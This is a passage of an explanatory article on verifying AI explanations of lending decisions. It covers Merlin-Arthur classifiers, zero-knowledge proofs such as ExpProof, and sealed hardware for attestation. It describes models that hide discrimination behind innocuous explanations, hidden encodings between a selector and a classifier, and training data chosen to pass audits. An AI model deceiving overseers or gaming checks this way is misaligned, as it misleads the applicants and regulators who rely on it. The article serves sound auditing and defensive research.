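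An auditor can't reliably detect the manipulation from average quality scores either. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, a search that was barred from changing sensitive features produced explanations that needed fewer changes on average than those from an unrestricted search. If the provider publishes its code and random seeds, an auditor can reproduce the explanation but can't find out how many other seeds or settings the provider tried first.

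A certificate could list all the minimal subsets. For the model with three warning signs, the list has three entries, and three runs confirm that it is complete by showing that no single sign is enough. But if a model rejects anyone with at least 10 of 20 signs, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 minimal explanations. For images, *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses a beam search, which follows only the most promising candidates, to find as many minimal subsets as it can. A verifier can check every subset on such a list but can't tell whether any are missing.

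Letting the verifier name a feature to test may be more practical. If the applicant suspects that her age mattered, changing only her age won't show it, because the other two signs would still get her rejected. The verifier should instead set the other signs at random and run the model with and without the age sign. Age changes the outcome in half of these settings, so ten random pairs of runs would miss its effect less than once in a thousand tries. A feature that matters in only one setting in a thousand would take about 4,600 pairs to find with 99% probability.

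Hinns and colleagues recommend removing the provider's discretion in advance through fixed ranking rules, seeds set by policy, and shared standards in fields such as banking. For robustly sufficient subsets, the verifier could choose the order in which the deletion algorithm tests features. The lender would want to test age first, because that keeps age out of the explanation. With a random order, the explanation includes age two-thirds of the time.

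The lender can't secretly use a different order, because the order determines the subset. For each feature in the explanation, the lender must supply a counterexample that changes only that feature and those the algorithm has already freed. Checking this takes no more work than checking an ordinary subset-minimal explanation.

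## Can a model be trained so that passing the check means more?

The checks described so far take the lender's model as given. A lender that is still building its model could train it together with the program that selects features, so that passing the check is better evidence about the prediction. One way is to add an opponent that exploits any code the two use to communicate. Another is to train the model to give sensible predictions when most of its input is missing.

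### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, train three programs, whose names come from a type of interactive proof. Arthur is a classifier that sees only a few features of each input and can answer "don't know". Merlin and Morgana each select features from the same input, Merlin to get Arthur to choose the right class and Morgana to get it to choose the wrong one. Arthur receives no information about which of them selected the features. After training, Arthur classifies inputs using the features Merlin selects, and those features are the explanation.

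Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could cheat. Suppose they have to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could send a patch of sea from every boat photograph and a patch of sky from every island photograph. Arthur would learn to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and would always be right. This is encoding, since Merlin's choice of patch conveys the class even though the patch itself doesn't.

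Morgana can exploit the code by sending the sky from a boat photograph, which makes Arthur answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to send something that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as part of the boat.

The same thing would happen to the lender's habit of naming A, the missed payment, for everyone it rejects. If the features are fair coin flips, one in five people the model approves has also missed a payment. Morgana could send A from each of their applications, and Arthur would wrongly answer "reject". If Merlin may send two features, he can send A and B for the rejected applicant, because nobody with a missed payment and no guarantor gets a loan.

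Arthur has to judge each message separately. Wäldchen and colleagues show why with pairs of neighbouring numbers. In one class the second number is higher, as in (3, 4), and in the other it is lower, as in (3, 2) or (5, 4). Nobody can infer the class from one number alone. If Arthur saw a message from each prover before answering, Merlin could always send the lower number, and Arthur could add one to get the other. If Morgana then sent the higher number, she would only confirm his result. But when Arthur sees one message at a time, Morgana can send the 4 from (3, 4), and he will add one and wrongly conclude that the pair is (5, 4).

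### A bound on precision

Wäldchen and colleagues measure the quality of Merlin's features by their *precision*. When Merlin selects features from an input, their precision is the proportion of all inputs sharing those values that belong to the same class as that input. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 means the features are useless for predicting the class, and a precision of 1 means they determine it.

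For most data, nobody can measure precision directly, because features detailed enough to indicate the class rarely occur twice in a dataset. But anyone with the three programs can measure two error rates on a test set:

- The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's features.
- The soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong class. "Don't know" doesn't count as an error here.

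Each is the rate for whichever class does worse. The average precision of Merlin's features is then at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / *B*).

*B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The relative strength α is Morgana's success rate divided by Merlin's, counting only inputs that contain one of the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur. The *asymmetric feature correlation* κ measures how much more a set of features bunches together in a few inputs of one class than in the other.

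With errors of ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02 and classes of equal size, the bound depends only on κ/α:

| κ/α | Average precision is at least |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 39 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.27 |

Above about 39, the guaranteed precision is worse than a coin flip. The precision bound also implies a minimum amount of information about the class. Knowing which of two equally common classes an input belongs to takes one bit, and Merlin's features are guaranteed to supply at least 0.63 bits on average in the first row but only 0.23 in the second.

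These are averages, so they are less informative about any one applicant. If the average precision is 0.93, up to 35% of Merlin's selections could still have a precision below 0.8, and if the average is 0.78, all of them could.

A 14-picture example from Wäldchen and colleagues shows why κ matters. The first class has six pictures of a single fish, each different, and one picture of six fruits. The second class has six pictures of a single fruit, each different, and one picture of all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so every feature has a precision of 0.5. Yet Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and this fails only for the one picture in each class that shows six items. Morgana can fool Arthur only on those same two pictures. Both errors are therefore 1/7, and κ is 6. The formula gives a correct lower bound on precision of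 0.36. Assuming that κ is 1 would give a bound of 0.71, which is wrong because the precision is only 0.5.

Nobody knows how to confirm that κ is small for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of features in an input, but if any subset of pixels counts as a feature, that number doubles with each added pixel. They assume that neither κ nor 1/α is large, and conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find a troublesome set of features even if a dataset contained one.

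For small tables of data, Morgana can try every subset of features she is allowed to send. If she may send seven of 14 features, there are 3,432 subsets. An exhaustive search never misses a feature that would fool Arthur, so α is at least 1, though κ remains unknown. Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee that doesn't involve κ, but it leaves out the inputs on which Arthur fails. In the example, those inputs are the two crowded pictures, which make the fish and fruits uninformative.

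### Hiding discrimination

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether a dishonest employer could use such a system to discriminate in secret. They took US census records and trained Merlin and Arthur to accept only men, with Merlin sending one feature per person. They penalised Merlin for sending the person's sex, and varied both this penalty and the weight of Morgana's attacks in Arthur's training:

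| Weight of Morgana's attacks | Penalty for showing sex | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Merlin sent the person's sex |
| 0 | 3.5 | Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Merlin sent the person's sex |
| 0.67 | 10 | Merlin hid the person's sex, and accuracy fell to 0.45 |

In the second row, the deception succeeds: the explanations show only education and working hours, but Arthur still accepts the men and rejects the women. A soundness test exposes this deception, because Morgana can send a man's working hours or a woman's education. In the last row, the system no longer discriminates, since an accuracy of 0.45 is close to chance.

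The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from the records because both strongly correlate with sex. When they left these fields in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex. Morgana can't stop this, because "husband" does indicate a man. The explanation would show "husband", and a person would have to recognise it as a stand-in for sex.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Small groups of pixels recur across these simple images, so the researchers could estimate the true precision. One feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. With κ and α set to 1, the bound was always below the measured precision. It was close to that precision when Merlin could send many pixels and far below it when he could send only a few, partly because Arthur then tended to stop classifying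 one of the two digits. This supports the assumption about κ and α, but only for two pairs of digits.

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require employers to use such classifiers and then test them with its own Morgana. The reliability of this test depends heavily on how strong that Morgana is. Suppose ε_c is 0.05 and a strong Morgana would fool Arthur on 20% of inputs, but the regulator's finds only a tenth of those cases. The regulator measures a soundness error of 0.02 and, if it assumes that α is 1, reports a precision of at least 0.93. The correct lower bound, with α = 0.1, is 0.78. The employer shouldn't supply the Morgana, because it would benefit from a weak one.

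### From pixels to concepts and documents

The original system doesn't scale well to large images. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) therefore let Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, CLIP, a large pretrained model that relates images to text, scores how well each word or phrase in a fixed vocabulary fits the image. Each prover then sends 32 of these scores to Arthur. For artificial scenes of coloured shapes, a different program describes the objects, and each prover sends 12 concepts.

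The table gives completeness and soundness as success rates, so higher is better:

| Dataset | Standard network's accuracy | Pixels: completeness, soundness | Concepts: completeness, soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 81.5% | 15.3%, 96.3% | 83.3%, 99.99% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 35.1%, 99.7% | 67.0%, 99.9% |
| COCOLogic, photographs with logical rules | 65.8% | 42.6%, 97.7% | 75.4%, 97.9% |
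| CLEVR-Hans3, artificial scenes | 97.9% | 96.6%, 99.99% | 98.9%, 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7, artificial scenes | 98.7% | 97.6%, 99.9% | 97.9%, 100% |

High soundness means little without completeness, since an Arthur who always answers "don't know" is perfectly sound. The pixel version failed in roughly this way on ImageNet. The concept version does far better, though on ImageNet it is nine percentage points less accurate than the standard network. It is more accurate than the standard network on other photographs, but the comparison is uneven because the concept version starts from CLIP. The soundness figures come from using a small trained network as Morgana, and a regulator with a stronger one might get lower figures.

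Concepts are easier to read than pixels, but the game covers only the step from concepts to class. If CLIP gives a photograph a high score for "coffee", the certificate doesn't show which part of the photograph produced the score. Turan and colleagues add that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, so they treat the bound as motivation and don't compute it.

They also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts, such as recognising a class by the grey cubes that appear in its training images. When all the training images for CLEVR-Hans3 had the shortcut, the system correctly classified 94.2% of test images that lacked it, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary classifier using the same concepts. When 1% of the training images (105 of them) lacked the shortcut, the system reached 97.1% and the ordinary classifier 94.8%. This makes sense because Morgana can only use features that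 occur in the data, so she has no counterexample to send if grey cubes always indicate the class there.

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth et al., 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from documents, with the language model as Arthur. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of the text, but Merlin keeps what supports the right answer while Morgana hides it. They find the sentences that matter by hiding one at a time and measuring how the probabilities of Arthur's answers change, which takes one run per sentence. Arthur should answer from Merlin's version and decline to answer from Morgana's, although a correct answer from Morgana's version also counts as sound.

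For Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, were:

| | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with Merlin and Morgana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the full text | 51% | 80% | 83% |
| Completeness | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Soundness | 35% | 26% | 90% |

The last two rows include only questions that the model answers correctly from the full text. Ordinary training made the model more accurate but also more likely to answer without evidence. The game largely fixed this with little downside, but on trivia questions the soundness of a different model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 91% to 85%.

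Deiseroth and colleagues convert these errors into a guaranteed number of bits of information about the answer, but their formula leaves out κ and α. With both errors at 10%, they get 0.28 bits. A κ of 2 would halve that, and a κ of 6, as in the fish and fruit example, would reduce it to zero. So the figures are guarantees only if κ is close to 1, which nobody has shown for text.

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a web article about the same project, Parcalabescu says that a weak Morgana makes the score too pessimistic. Wäldchen and colleagues' formula implies the opposite, as with the regulator above. A weak Morgana lowers the soundness error, which makes the score too optimistic. A weak Merlin does make the score too pessimistic, because it raises the completeness error. The sentences picked by the project's quick method closely matched those from an exhaustive search, which is more reassuring.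 The article also describes the score as applying to a single answer, though it is an average over test questions.

The article reports a test on the case file of a German hydrogen pipeline in August 2026. Each of 100 questions asked whether the facts met a legal condition, and the file didn't settle 22 of them. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the game recognised 20 of the 22, while the same model without it recognised 11. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and the newer Opus 5 only 6. The model trained with the game gave 5 wrong verdicts and Opus 4.8 gave 15, though Opus 4.8 answered the most questions correctly. Each system answered each question only once, so small differences might not recur in a second run.

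### Training a model to cope with missing features

A simpler idea is to train the model without an opponent, on inputs with features removed. In *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) argue that this is necessary because nobody can verify an attribution for a standard model. Verifying in their sense goes beyond checking a certificate, because the verifier would have to know whether removing a feature changed the prediction because the model used that feature or because the altered input was unlike its training data.

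The usual response is to look for a replacement rule that suits the model. Bhalla and colleagues instead fix the rule and adjust the model to suit it, a method they call Verifiability Tuning. They start with a copy of the original model and alternate between two steps:

1. For each training image, find a small set of pixels that preserves the copy's output when a plain colour replaces the rest.
2. Update the copy so that it gives the same output on the reduced image as on the full one, and the same output on the full image as the original model.

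The number of pixels shrinks each round. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023), the final version of the paper, renames the method Distractor Erasure Tuning.

The copies agreed with the original models on at least 99.5% of full images in three datasets, and on at least 97.5% when the copies saw only the reduced images. In one dataset, of chest X-rays, the researchers had added a barely visible patch of noise to every image of a healthy patient. Moving the patches to the pneumonia images reduced the original model's accuracy from 100% to 0%, which shows that it relied entirely on the patch. The new method's attributions had an overlap score of 0.82 with the patch, where 1 is an exact match. The best of four gradient-based methods, applied to the original model, scored 0.53.

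Bassan and colleagues (2025) train a network to output a sufficient subset of features along with its prediction. The network gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the subset. During training, the network makes a second pass in which the values of all features outside the subset are replaced. The training loss penalises wrong predictions, second predictions that differ from the first, and large subsets. This method avoids the hard search for a small subset but roughly doubles the training time.

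The replacement values match the type of sufficiency the network should learn. For the image results below, the researchers used an attack that searches for small changes to the other pixels that alter the prediction. For text, they used BERT's standard mask symbol:

| Dataset | Features in the subset | Subsets that passed | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
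| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89 |
| Pairs of sentences | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32 |

The network produces an explanation for an ImageNet photograph in about a ten-thousandth of a second, while the search for sufficient input subsets took over four minutes. But about one in five of the subsets it produces for ImageNet fails the check, so a verifier still has to check each one. For these images, passing means only that the attack found no counterexample.

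A more worrying problem appeared when the researchers trained the network on digits with random values in place of the missing pixels. Its subsets contained 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.1% of them preserved the prediction. A person couldn't identify a digit from five pixels in random noise. The same network chooses and reads the pixels, and there is no Morgana to penalise a code, so it may have learned to mark each digit with particular pixels, as the single-pixel explanations in Jethani and colleagues' work did. The certificates would then pass, but they would be little evidence of how the network recognises a complete image.

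*Input dropout*, which hides features at random during training, doesn't have this problem, because random masks can't carry a code. However, Bhalla and colleagues say that models trained this way predict poorly because they have to cope with so many different masks, and Bassan and colleagues warn that random masking may hide the features that matter most. Mild dropout can have little effect on accuracy. Carter and colleagues lost about one percentage point when they dropped a fifth of the pixels, but a certificate that keeps 5% of an image removes 95%.

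### Is it still the same model?

All these methods change or replace the model, so their certificates are about the model that makes the decisions only if the lender deploys the new one. The lender must then decide whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable. A loss of 4.7 points on ImageNet seems a lot for a lender to give up, while 0.3 points may be acceptable.

If the lender keeps the old model and uses the new one only for explanations, the objection is much stronger. If the two models agree on 99.5% of 10,000 applicants, their decisions still differ for 50 of them. The models can also reach the same decision for different reasons, as with the retrained model that used late fees instead of missed payments. Suppose the old model rejects an applicant only when there are both late fees and a missed payment, while the copy needs only the missed payment. A certificate that the missed payment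 is sufficient for rejection would then be true for the copy but false for the old model.

The verifier can deal with this by checking the certificate on the original model, so that the copy is only a fast way to search for subsets. Bhalla and colleagues found that their attributions generally beat gradient-based ones even when tested on the original model. Some subsets will fail there because the original model never learned to handle plain patches of colour, but those that pass give true claims about the model that made the decision.

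Training on reduced inputs can also make certificates pass more often without making them more informative. Hsia and colleagues raised faithfulness scores by having a model treat altered texts differently from complete ones, and a lender could do the same and call the result more explainable. The soundness test is a better safeguard than a high pass rate, because the regulator can choose the attacks after the lender has finished training. But the regulator needs to run Arthur, and a lender that wants to keep its model secret may not allow that.

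## How can an explanation be checked when the model is secret?

Nearly every check described so far requires someone to run the lender's model. A lender that treats its model as a trade secret may refuse to share it, which leaves the applicant with only the decision and the explanation that came with it, and these reveal little on their own. But the lender can use cryptography or special hardware to prove some claims about its model without revealing it.

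### What one explanation reveals

Suppose the lender rejects someone with the values (1, 0, 0, 0) and tells him the missed payment was the reason. He can confirm that he missed a payment and that the lender rejected him, but not that the lender rejects everyone who misses a payment. In fact, it would have approved him if he owned a home.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proved in *The Bouncer Problem* that one decision and its explanation can't show whether a remote model uses features that the provider wants to hide, even if the explanation has to fit both the person's data and the decision. For any decision, half of all possible models that ignore those features would have made the same decision.

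If two people differ only in the hidden features but get different decisions, those two decisions are enough to show that the model uses those features. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such people an incoherent pair. In the lender's model, eight pairs of applicants differ only in home ownership, and two of those pairs are incoherent. In one of them, the model rejects (1, 0, 0, 0) but approves (1, 0, 0, 1). A model that uses a hidden feature always has at least one incoherent pair, but in the worst case a tester has to try every input to find it.

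To see how rare such pairs are in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit dataset. They treated employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex and marital status as the hidden features, and swapped these between real customers' profiles. Swapping all of them changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. At those rates, a tester needs about 106 swaps to have a 99% chance of finding an incoherent pair in the first case, and about 1,700 in the second. (The paper gives 160 and 2,555, which correspond to a 99.9% chance.)

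That is a small number of queries for a computer program, but far more loan applications than one person can submit. The provider can also limit how many queries it answers, or recognise implausible profiles. Even if the tester finds no incoherent pair, the model may still have one.

### Pooling explanations from many customers

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study an auditor who can't choose the inputs, such as a consumer group that collects letters from a lender's customers. They treat a local explanation of the input *x* as a region *R_x* that contains *x* and a simple rule *g_x* that should match the model inside that region. LIME's rule is linear, and its region is a small neighbourhood of the input. For a claim that certain feature values guarantee rejection, the region is everyone who shares those values, and the rule is "always reject". Shapley scores don't fit this definition because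 they come with no clear region or rule.

The *local loss* of an explanation is how often its rule is wrong within its region:

*L*(*x*) = P(*g_x*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), given that *x*′ is in *R_x*),

where *x*′ is a random member of the population. If the lender says that a missed payment guarantees rejection and the features are fair coin flips, the local loss is 1/4.

The auditor picks a threshold γ and tries to estimate the share of customers whose explanations have a local loss of at least γ. An average loss wouldn't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones. The estimate may be off by up to ε₂, and the threshold may vary by a factor of 1 ± ε₁.

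How many customers this takes depends mainly on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

customers are enough. Their auditor splits the customers into two groups and uses the decisions in one group to test the explanations in the other. If every region holds at least 1% of the population and γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, the second term is a million.

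They also prove a lower bound. Let ε be the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. For any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, unless the number of customers exceeds a constant times

1/(ε λ^(1−*c*ε)),

where *c* is another constant. For small ε, both bounds grow roughly as 1/λ. The lower bound holds even when each region is a simple box, such as a range of incomes and a range of ages, and each rule predicts the same decision throughout its box.

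Accurate local explanations often cover tiny regions. In the extreme case, a region that contains only the customer always has a loss of 0, but she learns nothing from it except the decision in her own case. If applicants have 30 yes-or-no features set by fair coin flips, an explanation that specifies the values of 20 covers about one applicant in a million.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give an example with continuous features, in which the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions and the middle sphere has a different class from the other two. If a ball around a point on the outer sphere contains more than a 3^(1−*d*) share of the data, every linear rule misclassifies at least a sixth of the data in that ball. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. The example is artificial, but they argue that explanations of photographs apply just as narrowly, because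 nobody would expect a map of the important pixels in one photograph to help classify another.

These results are about the worst case and estimating the quality of all the explanations. Catching a particular lie can be much easier. If the lender keeps saying that a missed payment guarantees rejection, 20 letters from people who missed a payment would include at least one approval with 99.7% probability. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that explanations of small tables of data can be audited, but conclude that the auditor needs more access for larger models.

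### Committing to a model

The verifier doesn't need access to the model's weights. The three-run check uses only the model's outputs, so the lender could keep the model on its own server and answer the verifier's queries. But the lender could then answer with a model that looks better than the one it uses to decide on loans.

A commitment prevents this. Before anyone applies, the lender publishes a short string computed from the model's weights and a secret random number. The commitment is *binding*, meaning the lender can't find different weights that fit the same string, and *hiding*, meaning the string reveals nothing about the weights. Without the random number, a hash wouldn't always hide the model. With four yes-or-no features there are only 65,536 possible models, so if the file format were known, anyone could hash them all and see which one matched.

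The lender then needs to show that an output came from the committed weights. It can do this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The weights are the witness, but unlike with the witnesses in earlier sections, the prover does not reveal them. Soundness is slightly weaker than in the spot-check protocol for attribution scores, because it holds only against provers with realistic computing power.

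### How ExpProof proves a LIME explanation

Yadav and colleagues combine these tools in ExpProof, which works as follows:

1. The lender publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a secret random number. The network's architecture is public. LIME's settings are either public or also committed.
2. The customer sends her input and a random number of her own.
3. The lender adds the two random numbers together, and a hash function turns the sum into 300 altered copies of the input. The lender fixed its number before seeing hers, and she doesn't know the lender's, so neither can steer the choice of copies.
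4. The lender runs the model on the input and on every copy, and proves that all 301 outputs came from the committed weights.
5. It fits LIME's linear model to the outputs and proves that the fit is nearly the best possible.
6. It reveals the largest weights in the linear model (five in the experiments) and proves that they are the largest.

Step 5 avoids repeating LIME's optimisation inside the proof, which would be very slow. LIME looks for the weights *w* that minimise

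(1/2*n*) Σ π_i (*y_i* − *w*·*z_i*)² + α Σ |*w_j*|,

where *n* is the number of copies, *z_i* is a copy, *y_i* is the model's output on it and π_i is larger for copies closer to the input. The last term keeps the explanation short by penalising large weights. Along with its weights, the lender supplies a second list of numbers, from which the verifier's side of the proof can compute a lower bound on what any weights could achieve. If the lender's weights come within a small tolerance of that bound, they must be nearly optimal. The difference is called the *duality gap*.

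Take a single copy with *z* = 1, *y* = 1 and π = 1, and let α be 0.25. A weight *w* then costs

½(1 − *w*)² + 0.25|*w*|.

Any number *v* between −0.25 and 0.25 gives a lower bound of *v* − ½*v*² on this cost, whatever *w* is. With *v* = 0.25, the bound is 0.21875. The cost at a weight of 0.75 equals this bound, so that weight is optimal. At a weight of 0.25, the cost is 0.34375, and no permitted *v* brings the gap between the cost and the bound below 0.125. A lender that reported this weight would therefore fail the check under any smaller tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 would still accept any weight between about 0.61 and 0.89.

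Yadav and colleagues tested ExpProof on an income dataset and two credit datasets, with 14 to 23 features. Their neural networks had two layers of 16 units each, and their random forests had five or six trees. The maximum times given earlier (1.5 minutes to prove, 0.12 seconds to verify) are for the networks with standard LIME, where the proofs were at most 13 kilobytes long. The networks had to use numbers with four decimal places, which lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

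They also tried a variant called BorderLIME. If all 300 copies get the same prediction as the input, LIME has nothing useful to report. BorderLIME first searches in a few random directions for a nearby input with the opposite prediction, and then runs LIME around that input instead. These are the results for the version of LIME that they recommend, which draws the copies from a normal distribution and weights them all equally:

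| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 min | 0.11 s | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 min | 0.30 s | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 min | 0.14 s | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 min | 0.44 s | 17.3 KB |

BorderLIME's explanations matched the networks as well as standard LIME's, and sometimes better. But the customer receives only the linear weights. The nearby input with the opposite prediction stays inside the proof, even though this contrastive witness might be more useful to her than the weights.

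### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof rules out swapped models, convenient samples and invented weights, but it doesn't show that LIME's explanation is any good. If the model rejects all 300 copies, the lender can give a valid proof of a useless explanation. Using 5,000 copies made the explanations more accurate in Yadav and colleagues' tests, but proving one of these explanations would mean proving 5,001 runs of the model.

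It also doesn't rule out a model trained to make biased predictions while its explanations look innocuous, as Yadav and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that preventing this would take a zero-knowledge proof of the training itself. Even that might not be enough, because a lender could choose the training data to suit the check. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, chose training data to suit an accuracy audit and got a model that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The verifier should therefore choose its test inputs after the lender has committed.

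A more ordinary problem is that the proof can be valid even when the lender's input is wrong, for example because a credit agency's file wrongly records a missed payment. The applicant therefore needs to see the input, even if the model stays secret.

The lender's secrecy has limits too. The proof itself leaks nothing, but each explanation describes how the model behaves near one applicant, so a competitor who collected enough of them might build a decent copy.

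### Proving three runs instead of 301

A lender could use the same commitment to prove a simpler claim. For the rejected applicant, it would prove the model's outputs on (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), the inputs in the three-run check for {A}. The proof wouldn't need random samples or a linear fit. This is an inference from how ExpProof works, and Yadav and colleagues don't propose it.

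The saving could be large for bigger models, because proving a run takes much longer than doing it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a system from 2021 that needed 88.3 seconds to prove one run of VGG-16, an image network with 15 million parameters. If every run took that long to prove, the totals would be:

| Claim | Proved runs | Time to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A changed input flips the prediction | 2 | 3 minutes |
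| A subset passes the three-run check | 3 | 4 minutes |
| LIME with 300 copies | 301 | 7 hours |
| A subset's average output with random replacements, to within 0.05 | 1,060 | 26 hours |

These times are only a rough guide, because newer systems are faster and proving many runs together may save some work. *zkComposer* (2026) still describes proof times as substantial. It adds that most systems build a single proof for the whole model, so the graphics card's memory limits how large the model can be.

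The three-run proof reveals the model's outputs on two extra inputs. That hardly matters for a large model, but the lender's four-feature model has only 16 outputs, and each applicant would learn three of them. The limits of the three-run check also remain. The lender still chooses which true claim to prove, and a committed model can still treat altered inputs differently from real ones.

### Larger models and stronger claims

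ExpProof's networks are tiny by current standards. Researchers have since proved claims about much larger ones, though not about feature attributions.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, prove that a secret network's prediction stays the same for every input within distance ε of a given input. Their system, PANDA, produced a proof for a network with 2.9 million parameters in five minutes and verified it in ten seconds. As with ExpProof's linear fit, the prover does the difficult search outside the proof. It finds straight lines that bound each unit's output from above and below, then proves only that the lines are valid bounds and that the final result follows from them.

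This is close to proving that a subset is robustly sufficient when the other features can vary by up to ε, but PANDA lets every feature vary, whereas a sufficiency proof keeps the subset's features fixed. Giving each feature its own distance, with zero for those in the subset, looks like a modest change, since ε enters the calculation only when the prover turns its bounds into numbers. Zhong and colleagues don't make this change, so this is an inference. PANDA also doesn't split difficult problems into cases, as branch and bound does, so it would fail to prove some true guarantees.

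Wang and colleagues, whose proofs cover payments for training data, made their proofs faster by changing the attribution method. The usual method compares every training example with every test example and ranks the distances, which takes a lot of computation to prove. Theirs sorts similar examples into buckets and counts how many land together. Proofs took seconds to minutes, 13 to 68 times less than for specialised systems built on earlier approaches, and anyone could verify them in under 4.6 seconds. The scores did nearly as well as the usual ones on standard tests. Something similar might work for feature attributions, but people would first have to accept the new method as a reasonable explanation, because a proof would show only that the provider followed it.

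### Letting hardware vouch for the result

Some processors have a sealed area, called a *trusted execution environment*, whose contents the computer's owner can't read or change. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, use Intel's version to certify outputs from secret models:

1. The processor loads a program into the sealed area and hashes it.
2. The program reads the model and the input, runs the model, and hashes all three: model, input and output.
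3. The processor signs the hashes with a key that the lender can't read.
4. The verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificate. It also checks that the program's hash belongs to a program it trusts.

This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. Duddu and colleagues ran a VGG-16 network with 14.7 million parameters, nearly the same as the one that took 88.3 seconds to prove. The run took 0.35 seconds and the certification added 0.13. The experiments used different computers, but the proof took nearly 200 times as long as the run and certification together. For a small network that predicts income, certification took about 30 milliseconds and the run took less than one. Several runs can share a signature, so certifying three runs, or even 301, needn't take much longer than certifying one.

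Duddu and colleagues say their system could handle explanations the same way, but they didn't test this. The sealed area can run any Python program, so it could presumably do the whole three-run check on a secret model and sign the result.

The drawback is that the verifier has to trust Intel to certify only genuine processors, and trust that nobody has extracted a signing key. Duddu and colleagues cite attacks that threaten such keys, and leave the defence to the manufacturers. The lender has physical control of the machine, and if it extracted a key, it could sign any output it liked. This risk seems acceptable in a dispute about a consumer loan, since few lenders would break into a processor to win one. It would be harder to accept if a signature protected a whole business from regulators.

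The biggest providers of large language models don't currently offer this sort of evidence to people who use their services. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services as of May 2026. None of the four offered a certificate that binds an output to its input and model, or a zero-knowledge proof of a model's run. Anthropic and Google sign some of their models' intermediate reasoning so that their own systems can recognise it later, but the signature doesn't certify the final answer.

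Ansari estimates that running models in sealed hardware with attestation is two to three years away, and says the obstacle is vendors' product decisions, not missing technology. Ansari's estimate for certificates for each output and zero-knowledge proofs is five to ten years. Until then, people can delete the passages a model cites and ask again, but they have to trust that the same model answers each time. Lenders needn't wait as long, because a typical credit model is small enough for existing methods.

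### What the law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that significantly affects them. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require evidence that the explanation is accurate, or any means of checking it. A lender's letter that gives a missed payment as the reason for refusing a loan might well comply, even if the lender chose that reason because it is hard to contest.

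The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The December 2027 date applies to credit scoring. It is less clear whether the amendment also delays the right to an explanation, which is in a separate chapter of the Act but applies only to high-risk systems. The Austrian customer's right to an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet came from data protection law, which already applies.

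Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that explanations required by law would be useless if nobody could verify them. This is a slight overstatement, because a lender that lies in writing risks being caught if a court later examines its model. But that risk is small if the lender can give the court a different model from the one it used.

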